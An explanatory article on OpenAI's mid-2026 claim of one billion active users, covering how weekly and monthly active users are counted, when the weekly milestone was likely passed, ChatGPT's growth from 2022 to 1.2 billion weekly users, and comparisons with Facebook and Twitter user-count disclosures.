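# OpenAI's one billion active users: how the figure is counted, how it was reached and what it means

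## What OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026

On 31 July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that its artificial intelligence (AI) models had more than one billion active users and more than two million business customers. An active user is a person, account or device that a company counts as having used a product at least once in a stated period, such as a week. The announcement came less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI counted the users itself, and ChatGPT accounts for most of them.

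Both numbers come from OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), a post on the company's website by Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer. "Our models now reach more than one billion active users", Friar wrote, "and more than two million businesses." She did not define "active users" or "businesses", or explain how OpenAI calculated the numbers.

They take up one sentence in a post about the economics of running AI on a large scale. Friar argues that cheaper and more capable models attract more use, which brings in revenue and shows OpenAI what customers want. The company then puts the money into research and data centres, which make the next models cheaper and more capable. As evidence, Friar cites price cuts OpenAI made the day before and engineering work in which its own model GPT-5.6 Sol helped lower the cost of serving customers by 20 percent.

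The last part of the post is about infrastructure spending. Friar wrote that a company has to plan data centres years before it needs them, while demand changes much faster. Friar's list of the evidence OpenAI uses to make investment decisions starts with growth in users and workloads. The billion-user figure therefore supports OpenAI's case for spending on data centres, as evidence that there is demand for them.

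News outlets led with the user count. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) describes Friar's active users as "more than 1 billion people", which is a stronger claim because one person can hold several accounts.

### OpenAI's products

OpenAI was founded in 2015, but ChatGPT was its first consumer product, according to CTV News. A person types or speaks a request, and a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, writes a reply. Friar (2026) recalled in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" to find out what would happen if anyone could use such a model directly. By July 2026 the company had several products that ran on the same models. Friar listed ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API in the July post.

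ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched that same month, and Codex are agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps instead of answering one question at a time. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, a user might ask Work to research a topic and turn the result into a report or a spreadsheet, while Codex writes, tests and corrects software. Their uses overlap, since OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Codex?* (2026) also recommends Codex to people who don't write software, for jobs that involve many files and tools.

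The help page lists chat, Work and Codex as choices open to the same user, and one person may well use all three in a week. That person should be counted once in the total, so OpenAI cannot get an accurate number of users by adding up the users of each product.

Developers use OpenAI's API (application programming interface) to build its models into their own software. Someone who types a question into a shop's customer-service assistant may be reading the output of an OpenAI model without ever having opened an OpenAI product. OpenAI measures this business by volume of text. In an earlier post about its business customers, it reported 3 million weekly active users for Codex, but for the API it reported only the volume, more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

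AI companies measure and price the use of their models in tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 15 billion tokens are roughly 11 billion words. Companies charge separately for input tokens, the text a customer sends to the model, and output tokens, the text the model produces. The low-cost model GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens at the end of July.

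Token counts and user counts can differ widely, because an agent working for an hour produces far more text than a person asking for a recipe. Friar wrote that Codex accounted for 99.8 percent of weekly output tokens "across OpenAI". The figure seems to cover the company's own staff, since Friar went on to mention the finance team, and it does not measure what the billion users do.

### Daily, weekly and monthly active users

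Companies count active users over a day, a week or a month, and the choice greatly changes the number. Each count includes only distinct users, so someone who opens ChatGPT forty times in a week adds one to the weekly total.

Suppose ten people use an app. Two open it every day, three once a week and five once a month. The app has two or three active users on an average day, about six in an average week and ten in a month. All three figures describe the same people and the same behaviour. For any product, the weekly figure is at least as high as the daily figure for any day in that week, and no higher than the monthly figure for a month that contains the week.

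A billion weekly users is therefore a stronger claim than a billion monthly users. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* made this point when comparing ChatGPT with social networks, which usually report monthly users.

ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users and one billion weekly users at different times. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* reported an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that the app had reached one billion monthly users in May 2026. By OpenAI's internal count, the weekly total was still short of a billion in late July. Sensor Tower and OpenAI use different methods, so the gap between the two dates is approximate. News stories from mid-2026 about ChatGPT's billion users can refer to either milestone.

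### A figure with no period and no product

Earlier statements from OpenAI had specified both the period and the product. In August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that ChatGPT was on track to reach "700M weekly active users" that week, as quoted in a blog post by the software developer Willison (2025). eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* likewise described the 900 million that OpenAI reported in February 2026 as the number of people using ChatGPT every week. On 31 July Friar wrote "active users" without giving a period, and referred to "our models" instead of ChatGPT.

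The change from "ChatGPT" to "our models" widens what the number may include. CTV News reported that it covered all of OpenAI's interfaces, chiefly ChatGPT but also Codex and ChatGPT Work, and TechRepublic named the same three products. Neither listed the API. Read literally, "our models reach" could still include people who use the models through other companies' software, although OpenAI would have trouble counting them because those companies, not OpenAI, know who they are.

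Codex alone would have added little to the total. Earlier in the year it had 3 million weekly users, about a third of one percent of ChatGPT's 900 million, and many of them presumably used ChatGPT too. Codex had probably grown by July, but it would have had to grow many times over to change the total noticeably.

It matters more that Friar did not specify whether the figure counted weekly or monthly users. If it was monthly, OpenAI had passed one billion about two months earlier, by Sensor Tower's estimate. If it was weekly, OpenAI had just reached a mark it had originally hoped to reach by the end of 2025. CTV News compared the figure with February's 900 million weekly users, treating it as a weekly count. That is the natural reading, since OpenAI usually reports weekly users, but Friar's post does not confirm it.

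Readers also can't add the two figures in Friar's sentence, because an employee who uses ChatGPT through an employer's plan may be one of the billion users while working for one of the two million businesses.

### When the weekly count passed one billion

Three days before Friar's post, on the evening of 28 July in California, the technology news site The Information reported that ChatGPT was "on the precipice" of one billion weekly active users. Its reporters, Stephanie Palazzolo and Erin Woo, relied on figures OpenAI had shared internally. Other outlets almost immediately blurred the distinction between nearing one billion users and reaching it. The Next Web headlined its article *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), but wrote in the text that ChatGPT was still "on the verge".

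OpenAI appears to have first described the billion as a weekly figure on 13 August, when it announced the appointment of Dali Rajic as chief revenue officer. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its products had passed a billion weekly active users and were in use at over two million businesses, "twice as many as a year ago". The doubling can only apply to the businesses, because Turley had put ChatGPT at about 700 million weekly users a year earlier, and growth from there to a billion is about 43 percent.

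On 31 August OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a post about advertising, tied the weekly figure to ChatGPT by name. It credits the free, advertising-supported version with helping to keep ChatGPT "available to more than 1 billion weekly active users". On 8 September Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) repeated the July sentence but changed "our models" to "our products", specified that the users were weekly active users, and raised the number of businesses to 2.5 million.

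Later accounts put the milestone in August. In October, The News in Data wrote that OpenAI had dated it to that month, with reports ranging from 6 August to a mid-August snapshot that OpenAI confirmed on 8 September. The article does not identify the reports behind the earlier date, and Friar's post of 8 September does not mention a snapshot. The two dates could both be right, since the count may have passed a billion some days before the snapshot was taken. OpenAI's announcement of 13 August indicates that the count had passed a billion by then, at least for its products combined. On this evidence, the weekly count most likely passed a billion between 6 and 13 August.

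If ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users only in August, Friar's "more than one billion" on 31 July cannot have been ChatGPT's weekly users alone. OpenAI may have counted over a longer period, such as a month, or included people who used only Codex or ChatGPT Work. Including those people would have been enough if ChatGPT was within a few million of a billion, which is consistent with the report in The Information. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have passed a billion weekly users in the last days of July, and the August dates may record when OpenAI checked or confirmed the number. It is unclear from OpenAI's published statements which explanation is right. August is a safer date for the weekly milestone than 31 July, when OpenAI announced its figure.

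The difference between ChatGPT and all OpenAI's products has mattered less since then, partly because the company now sells Work and Codex under the ChatGPT name. In late September, OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", according to The News in Data. By 3 December 2026, it had told reporters that ChatGPT itself had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report.

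## How an active user is counted

To produce a figure such as one billion weekly users, OpenAI has to decide what someone must do to count as active, how to recognise a returning user, which days to include and which products to add together. The company has not published the whole procedure. Its researchers have explained parts of it, but for studies that cover fewer users, so their definitions may not apply to the headline total.

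### The qualifying action

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (30 June 2026) gives the clearest recent definition. OpenAI counts a user as active in a given month if they sent a message in the seven days before the month began. For June 2026, that means 25 to 31 May. A user who sent one message that week would count the same as one who sent two hundred, but opening the app only to reread an old conversation would not count.

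OpenAI counts people who send ChatGPT a message, which is a stricter test than counting visitors. Apple occasionally reports "weekly active visitors" to its App Store, and its wording suggests that opening the store is enough to be counted. That figure was 813 million in June 2025, according to *The WAU effect* (WAU stands for weekly active users), an essay by the mobile-industry analyst Eric Seufert on Mobile Dev Memo. OpenAI would get a higher number if it counted ChatGPT's visitors in the same way.

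OpenAI has not confirmed that it applies the message test to the headline total. In the June post, it measured growth relative to July 2023 and gave no totals. It also excluded users under 18 and counted only individual plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), not accounts held through an organisation. Friar mentioned no such exclusions in her posts.

Agents make the test harder to apply. A user can give Codex a long job on Sunday evening and leave it running into Monday. If the user sends nothing else in the new week, OpenAI could reasonably count them as active or inactive for that week, and it has not said which it does.

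OpenAI also publishes a data set on ChatGPT use, called OpenAI Signals, but its original version, 1.0, doesn't include a user count. The data dictionary for that version lists 16 files, and every value in them is either a share of messages, such as the fraction that concern writing, or a rank. OpenAI calculated the values from 100,000 messages a month, sent by adults on consumer plans, and added random noise to protect privacy.

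In October, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) released a third version of the data set, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, which covers messages up to September 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) still excludes Codex and the plans that organisations buy, so outsiders can't use it to check the one billion figure.

### Accounts, browsers and people

OpenAI cannot count people directly, so it counts accounts and browsers. The fullest explanation of this method is in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by the company's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming. The paper charts weekly active users on ChatGPT's consumer plans since the launch.

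The researchers counted signed-in users by distinct login credentials, meaning email addresses. They counted people who used ChatGPT without signing in by distinct browser cookies. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise that browser later.

Both methods can count one person twice. Someone with two email addresses can have two accounts. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in counts as two users if, in the same week, they use both a phone and a laptop, or clear their browser's cookies and come back. The researchers therefore expected their count to be somewhat higher than the number of people, but they did not estimate by how much.

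The paper's analysis of what people write about covers a narrower group of users than its user count does. The analysis excludes under-18s and people who are not signed in, as United Nations University noted in a summary, as well as business and education accounts.

A second account inflates the weekly total only if its owner uses both accounts in the same week. Heavy users have a reason to do this, because OpenAI limits how many messages people can send on the free plan, and they can switch accounts when they run out. Sharing has the opposite effect, since a couple who use one paid subscription are counted as one user. Duplicate accounts are probably more common than shared ones because a free account costs nothing, but OpenAI has published no figures on either.

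Duplicates also add up over time. A person who never signs in and clears their cookies every Sunday night counts as one user each week but four users over four weeks. A monthly total therefore overstates the number of people by more than a weekly total does, at least among those who don't sign in. In this respect, OpenAI's preference for weekly figures makes its count more accurate.

Automated accounts are another possible source of error, since programs can send messages too. In the June post, OpenAI excluded banned users from one analysis of how people's habits change in the months after they sign up. It has not said whether it excludes banned or automated accounts from the headline total.

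### Adding plans and products together

The headline total covers more plans than the working paper does. The 700 million weekly users OpenAI announced in August 2025 included people on company and university plans as well as individual ones, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. Yet OpenAI gave the same figure the following month when it announced the working paper, which covers only consumer plans.

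The two statements are compatible because organisations' plans were then a very small part of the total. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users and about 2 million paying business users. Those business users were about half of one percent of the total, too few to affect a figure that OpenAI rounds to the nearest hundred million.

Adding the two kinds of plan together creates another way to count one person twice. An employee may have a work account under one email address and a private account under another, and OpenAI has not said whether it tries to match them. When business users made up half a percent of the total, the error could not have been larger than that, but it can grow as more employers buy ChatGPT.

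Double counting should be less of a problem across Chat, ChatGPT Work and Codex, because a person can use all three with one login and OpenAI could count each account once.

### Whether "reach" includes other companies' apps

The verb Friar chose could cover people who use OpenAI's models only through other companies' software. In the September post, Friar wrote that "developers extend our reach further" by building applications that OpenAI would not have thought of. "Reach" there includes the people who use those applications, but "further" suggests that they are in addition to the billion weekly users Friar had mentioned a paragraph earlier.

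OpenAI probably leaves out people who use its models through other companies' products, since it can't easily tell them apart. A thousand customers of one shop may look like a single account making a thousand requests, which is presumably why OpenAI has measured API use in tokens rather than users.

The July figure also seems too small to include the customers of every company that builds on the API. Three days before the announcement, ChatGPT alone had just under a billion weekly users, according to The Information. Adding those customers would probably have made the total much larger.

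People who use ChatGPT through Apple's software are harder to classify. In December 2024 Apple began letting its voice assistant, Siri, hand some requests to ChatGPT, even for people without a ChatGPT account. OpenAI has not said whether such a request makes someone an active user.

### Ten people over four weeks

Suppose ten people use an app over four weeks, the app's maker can identify every user perfectly, and the maker releases a new image feature in week 3. The table shows on how many days each person sent a message.

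| Person | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Active days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ema | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Femi | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grace | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hugo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weekly active users** | **6** | **6** | **7** | **5** | |

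All ten people sent at least one message, so the app has ten monthly active users, if four weeks count as a month. It has between five and seven weekly active users, with an average of six. The users' active days total 72, which divided by 28 gives an average of about 2.6 daily active users. The maker could truthfully tell investors that the app has ten users, seven or fewer than three, depending on whether it reports the monthly count, the highest weekly count or the daily average.

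The table also shows why a weekly total can't exceed the total for the month that contains it. Anyone who was active in week 3 was also active in the month, so a list of the month's users must include every name on the list for week 3. The monthly list can't be longer than the four weekly lists put end to end, either, because a name that appears on several of them goes on the monthly list only once. If W₁ to W₄ are the numbers of users in each week and M is the number in the month, then:

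largest of (W₁, W₂, W₃, W₄) ≤ M ≤ W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + W₄

In the example the limits are 7 and 24, and M is 10.

This rule applies only if both totals cover the same products and use the same method. A weekly total for September can be higher than a monthly total for May if the product grew over the summer. A research firm's estimate of monthly users can be lower than the company's own weekly count because the two measured different things.

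Where M falls between the limits depends on how often people come back. If an app's only users are the same six people every week, it has six weekly and six monthly users, a ratio of one. If six new people try it each week and none return, it has six weekly and 24 monthly users, a ratio of four.

If a share r of each week's users come every week and the rest come in only one of the month's four weeks, the ratio of monthly to weekly users is r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 3r. For example, the ratio is two if two-thirds of each week's users come every week.

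Seufert thinks ChatGPT's ratio of monthly to weekly users may be about that high. He suggests that nearly a billion weekly users could correspond to two billion or more monthly users, because he expects many people to try ChatGPT, leave and come back much later. He infers this without monthly figures from OpenAI. Sensor Tower estimates that the ChatGPT app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026, when OpenAI was already citing more than 900 million weekly users. This suggests a ratio closer to one, although counting people who use only the website would raise it.

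### Choosing a favourable week

Most large consumer apps report monthly users, and Seufert asks in Mobile Dev Memo why OpenAI does not. One reason he gives is that a weekly figure is hard to compare with other companies' figures, and another is that it makes each user look more valuable. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $20 billion, or about $22 for each of 900 million weekly users. If ChatGPT had twice as many monthly users as weekly users, the revenue per monthly user would be about $11.

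Seufert also argues that a weekly figure can hide how close ChatGPT is to running out of new users. He assumes that a consumer app can reach at most about four billion people, though he accepts that others may disagree. On that assumption, a product with one billion users would seem to have plenty of room to grow, while one with two billion would already have reached half the people it could.

His most specific charge is that weekly figures are open to what he calls "reporting-window engineering". A new model brings back people who had stopped using ChatGPT, and OpenAI decides when to release the model and when to announce a user count. A monthly total would rise less after the same release, because it already includes many of the people who come back.

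Suppose that, in the ten-person example, Ines and Jun came only to try the image feature. The feature then raised the total for week 3 from five users to seven, or 40 percent, and the total for the month from eight to ten, or 25 percent. If the app's maker announced only the week 3 figure, it would report seven weekly users for an app that averages six.

OpenAI has reported its total often enough for a rough test of the argument. If it had been picking unusually good weeks, some of its figures should look too high given the later ones.

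By April 2025 OpenAI's new image feature had gone viral because it could imitate the art of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. In an interview that month with the conference organisation TED, chief executive Sam Altman suggested that the number of users had doubled in a few weeks and that about one in ten people in the world now used OpenAI's systems, Fortune reported. A tenth of the world's population is about 820 million people. But ChatGPT was only approaching 700 million weekly users in August, and OpenAI did not announce 800 million until October, about six months after the interview. The count may have risen sharply in April and then fallen back, or Altman may have been speaking loosely or thinking of a period longer than a week.

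The official announcements fit Seufert's argument less well. When Nick Turley announced the 700 million in August 2025, OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5 model, as VentureBeat noted. A company looking for the most flattering week would have waited for the release. Turley also compared the figure with 500 million at the end of March, when the image feature was already drawing people in. That raised the starting figure and made the growth since then look smaller.

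Later figures held up too. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and *OpenAI says weekly users top 900 million as AI reshapes work* (Lagonsin, 2026) found that OpenAI was using the same threshold in April. In July, The Information obtained a figure just short of a billion, which is especially useful because OpenAI had shared it internally and not chosen it for publicity. It is consistent with the public figures before and after it. The company first cited 1.2 billion in late September. Its consumer product lead, Adam Fry, gave the same number on 2 November, according to the research firm Sacra, and OpenAI was still citing more than 1.2 billion in early December. These last figures span more than two months, so a single good week would not explain them.

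But this test would miss smaller adjustments. "More than 900 million" is a minimum, so OpenAI could have kept using it after a drop from 940 million to 910 million. A single good week can also bring a milestone forward. Between February and July 2026, ChatGPT gained about 100 million weekly users, or roughly 20 million a month, so a week 2 percent above the trend would have taken it past one billion about a month early. The choice of week could therefore plausibly have moved the date of the milestone by a few weeks, but ChatGPT could not have reached it without the underlying growth.

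The rise from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in the autumn resembles what Seufert describes, since it came around when OpenAI introduced a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Weekly totals cannot show whether those new users stayed or others kept replacing them.

OpenAI could remove most of the doubt with data it already has. For the June post, it counted the users who were active in the last seven days before each month began. That window is fixed in advance, so nobody can pick a week with a higher count afterwards. OpenAI published the results only as growth relative to July 2023. If it also published the totals, readers could compare them with the headline figures month by month.

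### What listed companies disclose

Publicly traded companies have had to be more open about their user counts. Facebook listed its shares in May 2012, a few months before it passed one billion monthly users. In its quarterly report for April to June of that year, it reported 955 million monthly users and estimated that about 83 million of those accounts were duplicate or false. Duplicates made up 4.8 percent of the total. Another 2.4 percent were personal profiles set up for a business, a pet or something else that was not a person, and 1.5 percent belonged to spammers and other rule-breakers.

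Facebook based the estimates on samples of accounts that its staff reviewed, and the estimates changed as its methods improved. In 2017 it raised its estimate of duplicate accounts from 6 percent to 10 percent of monthly users. Facebook had more than two billion monthly users by then, so the estimate rose by about 80 million accounts.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT has a similar share of duplicates. The share could well be higher, because Facebook required people to sign in and allowed each person only one account, while ChatGPT does neither. If, for illustration, 5 to 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users were duplicates, a count of one billion would represent 900 to 950 million people, and a count of 1.2 billion would represent at least 1.08 billion. On that assumption, a billion people were using ChatGPT every week by late September 2026, though not yet in August.

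Twitter had to correct its published figures twice. In October 2017 it told shareholders that it had overstated its monthly users since late 2014, by one to two million in a typical quarter. It had been counting users of other companies' apps that sent login codes by text message through a Twitter service. OpenAI would make the same kind of error if it counted people who had only used an app built on its API.

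Twitter made the second correction in April 2022. It had let people link several accounts so that they could switch between them easily, and for three years it had counted all the linked accounts as active when someone used one of them. Twitter lowered its daily total for the final quarter of 2021 from 216.6 million to 214.7 million, or by less than 1 percent.

Auditors had not approved any of these numbers. They check a company's financial statements, and user counts normally appear elsewhere in its reports. But a stock market listing does bring obligations. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, issued guidance telling companies that publish such measures to define them clearly, explain how they calculate them and disclose any important change in the method. Investors can also sue over misleading figures. Errors can still go unnoticed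 for a long time, as Twitter's three-year mistake shows, but a company that finds one has a strong reason to admit it.

OpenAI took the first formal step towards a listing on 8 June 2026, when it filed confidentially for an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). The SEC reviews confidential filings before investors can read them, and OpenAI does not appear to have made its documents public since. Under American rules it must do so at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. That could be some way off, since Friar had told associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026).

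## How ChatGPT grew from launch to 1.2 billion weekly users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users about a year after its launch and passed a billion in August 2026. It grew quickly from the second half of 2024 to October 2025 and then much more slowly for about ten months. In August and September 2026 it gained roughly 200 million users in less than two months.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI announces totals at irregular intervals, often at a product event or when it raises money. *Sam Altman says '10% of the world now uses our systems'* (Nolan, 2025) gives 300 million weekly users for December 2024 and cites a company spokesperson for 400 million in February 2025. Turley's figures for March and August 2025 come from the post that Willison (2025) quoted. At OpenAI's developer conference, DevDay, on 6 October 2025, Altman compared the 100 million weekly users of 2023 with more than 800 million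 that day (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI published its last total before the billion in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), a post about a $110 billion investment, and its latest total after it in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

The August 2024 figure of 200 million is less certain. It comes from a Korean news article, 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, which also reports a million sign-ups in ChatGPT's first five days. The article gives 500 million weekly users for August 2025, when Turley had already announced 700 million, so it contains at least one error. However, its August 2024 figure is consistent with the figures before and after it.

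| Date | Weekly active users | Source of the figure | Users added per month since the row above | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | (1 million sign-ups) | 문 | | |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Altman, in Willison | | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 문 | 10 million | 7% |
| December 2024 | 300 million | Nolan | 30 million | 14% |
| February 2025 | More than 400 million | Nolan | 40 million | 12% |
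| End of March 2025 | 500 million | Turley, in Willison | 80 million | 19% |
| 4 August 2025 | 700 million | Turley, in Willison | 50 million | 8% |
| 6 October 2025 | More than 800 million | Altman, in Willison | 50 million | 7% |
| 27 February 2026 | More than 900 million | OpenAI | 20 million | 3% |
| 13 August 2026 | More than 1 billion | OpenAI's announcement of Dali Rajic's appointment | 20 million | 2% |
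| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI | 130 million | 13% |

The last column gives the constant monthly growth rate that would take the total from one figure to the next. For example, ChatGPT grew from 400 million to 800 million weekly users in about seven and a half months of 2025, or nearly 10 percent a month.

Growth rates over short intervals are the least reliable, because OpenAI rounds its totals and does not give the exact day it passed them. If "more than 400 million" in February 2025 meant 430 million, ChatGPT added about 55 million users a month through the end of March rather than 80 million. The differences between longer periods are too large for rounding to explain. ChatGPT gained 500 million weekly users in the ten months before October 2025 and 200 million in the ten months after.

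Many histories of ChatGPT also say that it reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that figure from web traffic data, and it referred to monthly users. Nolan repeats it as a monthly figure, but in March 2026 OpenAI (2026) called itself "the fastest to 100 million users" without saying whether it meant weekly or monthly users. Monthly counts run higher than weekly ones, so ChatGPT probably had well under 100 million weekly users in January 2023 and grew over the year, even though comparing the UBS estimate directly with OpenAI's weekly totals would suggest no growth between January and November.

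OpenAI's own user counts may also not be comparable over time. In April 2024 the company began letting people use ChatGPT without signing in, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that it is unclear when OpenAI started including signed-out users in its public totals. By late July 2025 the total that included them was above 700 million, which matches what Turley announced a few days later. If OpenAI did add these users, it had probably done so by then. Some of the growth in 2024 or early 2025 would then reflect a wider definition, but the later slowdown would be unaffected.

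### Why ChatGPT grew so fast up to October 2025

The free version of ChatGPT surely helps explain how the product became so large, but it has been available since launch, so it cannot by itself explain why growth sped up in late 2024.

In May 2024 OpenAI gave free users access to GPT-4o, then its newest model. For the previous year, its best models had mostly been for subscribers. ChatGPT gained about 10 million weekly users a month between November 2023 and August 2024, and about 30 million a month between August and December 2024. The better free model is a plausible reason for the faster growth, but OpenAI released several other features in those months and has published nothing showing how many users each one brought in.

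A month before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without signing in. This could have brought in newcomers who were put off by that step. It could also have raised the count without adding anyone, because OpenAI may count a signed-out visitor more than once. Separating the two effects would require monthly data on how many weekly users were signed in.

The evidence is better for the image feature of March 2025, because it includes a figure from soon after the launch. Nolan reported that, according to Altman, ChatGPT got a million sign-ups in a single hour after the launch, compared with five days for the first million in 2022. OpenAI's systems had trouble keeping up with demand. Few other things could bring in so many people so quickly, so the feature almost certainly caused a surge.

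How much of the surge lasted is harder to work out, because the announced figures don't show how ChatGPT would have grown without the image feature. Between December 2024 and February 2025, before the feature existed, ChatGPT gained about 40 million weekly users a month, or about 12 percent a month. If it had kept adding 40 million a month, it would have had about 620 million by early August, 80 million fewer than the actual 700 million. But if it had kept growing by 12 percent a month, it would have reached roughly 740 million without any surge, in which case the image feature may not have raised the total for long.

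The image feature added to growth that was already fast. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 200 million to 400 million in under six months, between August 2024 and February 2025, which was faster than they doubled during 2025.

Some accounts credit India and cheaper subscriptions for the growth. In August 2025 Friar said that 85 percent of weekly users were outside the United States, according to *Sarah Friar* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview. The summary lists India first among the countries where ChatGPT had a large following. This indicates where users lived at one time, but measuring how much of the growth came from India would require figures from two dates.

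The evidence that cheaper plans drove growth is weaker. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, which cost less than $5 a month, in India that same August. Someone who moves from the free version to Go is already an active user, so the upgrade doesn't increase the weekly total. Go could still have helped if its higher limits kept people from leaving or its publicity attracted new users. But ChatGPT was gaining about 50 million users a month in the months before the launch, continued at that rate for two months after it, and then grew more slowly.

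### Why growth slowed after October 2025

ChatGPT's weekly user count rose by 25 percent from October 2025 to August 2026. At that rate, it would take more than two and a half years to double.

ChatGPT was still growing, at least over the period as a whole. On 18 January 2026 Friar wrote that weekly and daily users "continue to produce all-time highs", but gave no number, and a record high can be a very small increase. OpenAI did not announce a new total until late February, when it reported 900 million. On 31 March it was still citing more than 900 million.

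ChatGPT's growth slowed in the autumn of 2025 after users reacted badly to GPT-5 and as competition increased, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, which summarises a July 2026 report by The Information.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and at first withdrew the older models. Many people complained that the new model was colder than GPT-4o, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for subscribers. ChatGPT still grew from 700 million to more than 800 million weekly users between 4 August and 6 October, adding about as many users per month as in the spring and early summer. This suggests that the complaints did not drive large numbers of people away at once.

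Disappointment could have had a delayed effect if users stayed for a few months until a rival offered something better, or stopped recommending ChatGPT to their friends. But in late February 2026 OpenAI said that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers. Paying users are a small minority and may not resemble the rest, but record subscriptions would be surprising if ChatGPT had lost its users' goodwill six months earlier.

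There is more evidence for competition. The research firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the AI app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while the share held by Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent (Fortune, 2026). Altman warned employees to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's momentum, according to PYMNTS.

However, ChatGPT's share can fall without users leaving. Its weekly total more than doubled in the year its share fell by a third, so the other apps must have grown even faster. Gemini gained 10.5 percentage points while ChatGPT lost 23.8, so more than half of the lost share went to apps other than Gemini. The estimates also compare one January with the next, so they cover nine months of fast growth for ChatGPT as well as the start of the slowdown. Showing that Gemini caused the slowdown would take data on individuals,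 such as how many people stopped using ChatGPT when they started using Gemini, or chose Gemini as their first chatbot.

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, is unlikely to have slowed ChatGPT's growth in the autumn of 2025, although 문 blames it as well as Google. Claude's mobile app had about 9 million monthly users in August 2025, according to an estimate from the research firm Similarweb published by The News in Data, too few to hold back a product with 700 million weekly users. A year later the estimate was 157 million, enough to matter, but by then ChatGPT's growth was picking up again. Anthropic may have had an indirect effect, because it was winning business customers and OpenAI responded. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, dates OpenAI's new emphasis on business customers to late 2025.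 If OpenAI put its best engineers to work on business products, it might well have attracted fewer new consumers, but this is an inference from the timing.

Another explanation for the slowdown is that ChatGPT was running out of people who were easy to win over. The Next Web argued in July that it is much harder for a product with a billion users to keep up its rate of growth than for one with a hundred million. This is true of percentage growth, since 50 million new users are 50 percent of 100 million but only 5 percent of a billion. But the number of users ChatGPT added each month also fell, from about 50 million to about 20 million, which the larger base alone can't explain. A shortage of people left to persuade could explain it, and that seemed reasonable in July. Growth over the next two months makes it less convincing, unless something other than new users explains most of the rise.

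In the January post, Friar wrote that OpenAI firmly believed more computing power would have brought in customers sooner. The events of March 2025 give this some support, because OpenAI's systems were overloaded and it could not serve everyone who wanted to make images. The longer-run figures fit less well. User growth slowed towards the end of 2025 even though OpenAI's computing capacity more than tripled that year, from 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Capacity may still have been short because each user was asking for more, but Friar was also making a case for spending on data centres.

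Advertising does not seem to have affected ChatGPT's growth much. OpenAI began testing advertisements in early 2026, and by the end of March the test was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. ChatGPT gained about 20 million users a month both before and after the test began.

Of these explanations, competition for people choosing their first chatbot seems the most likely to have mattered. The reaction to GPT-5 probably mattered less than press accounts suggest. Both are judgements, because OpenAI has never published how many people start and stop using ChatGPT each month. Growth could have slowed because fewer people joined or because more people left.

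### The missed target

OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to internal figures that The Information obtained. ChatGPT was still just short of a billion when The Information published its report in late July 2026. OpenAI first cited a billion weekly users on 13 August, about seven and a half months after its target date.

Some outlets described the target differently. The Express Tribune, citing several American news organisations, wrote that OpenAI had expected to reach a billion users "earlier this year", meaning early 2026. The Information's version is more reliable because its reporters worked from the company's own information.

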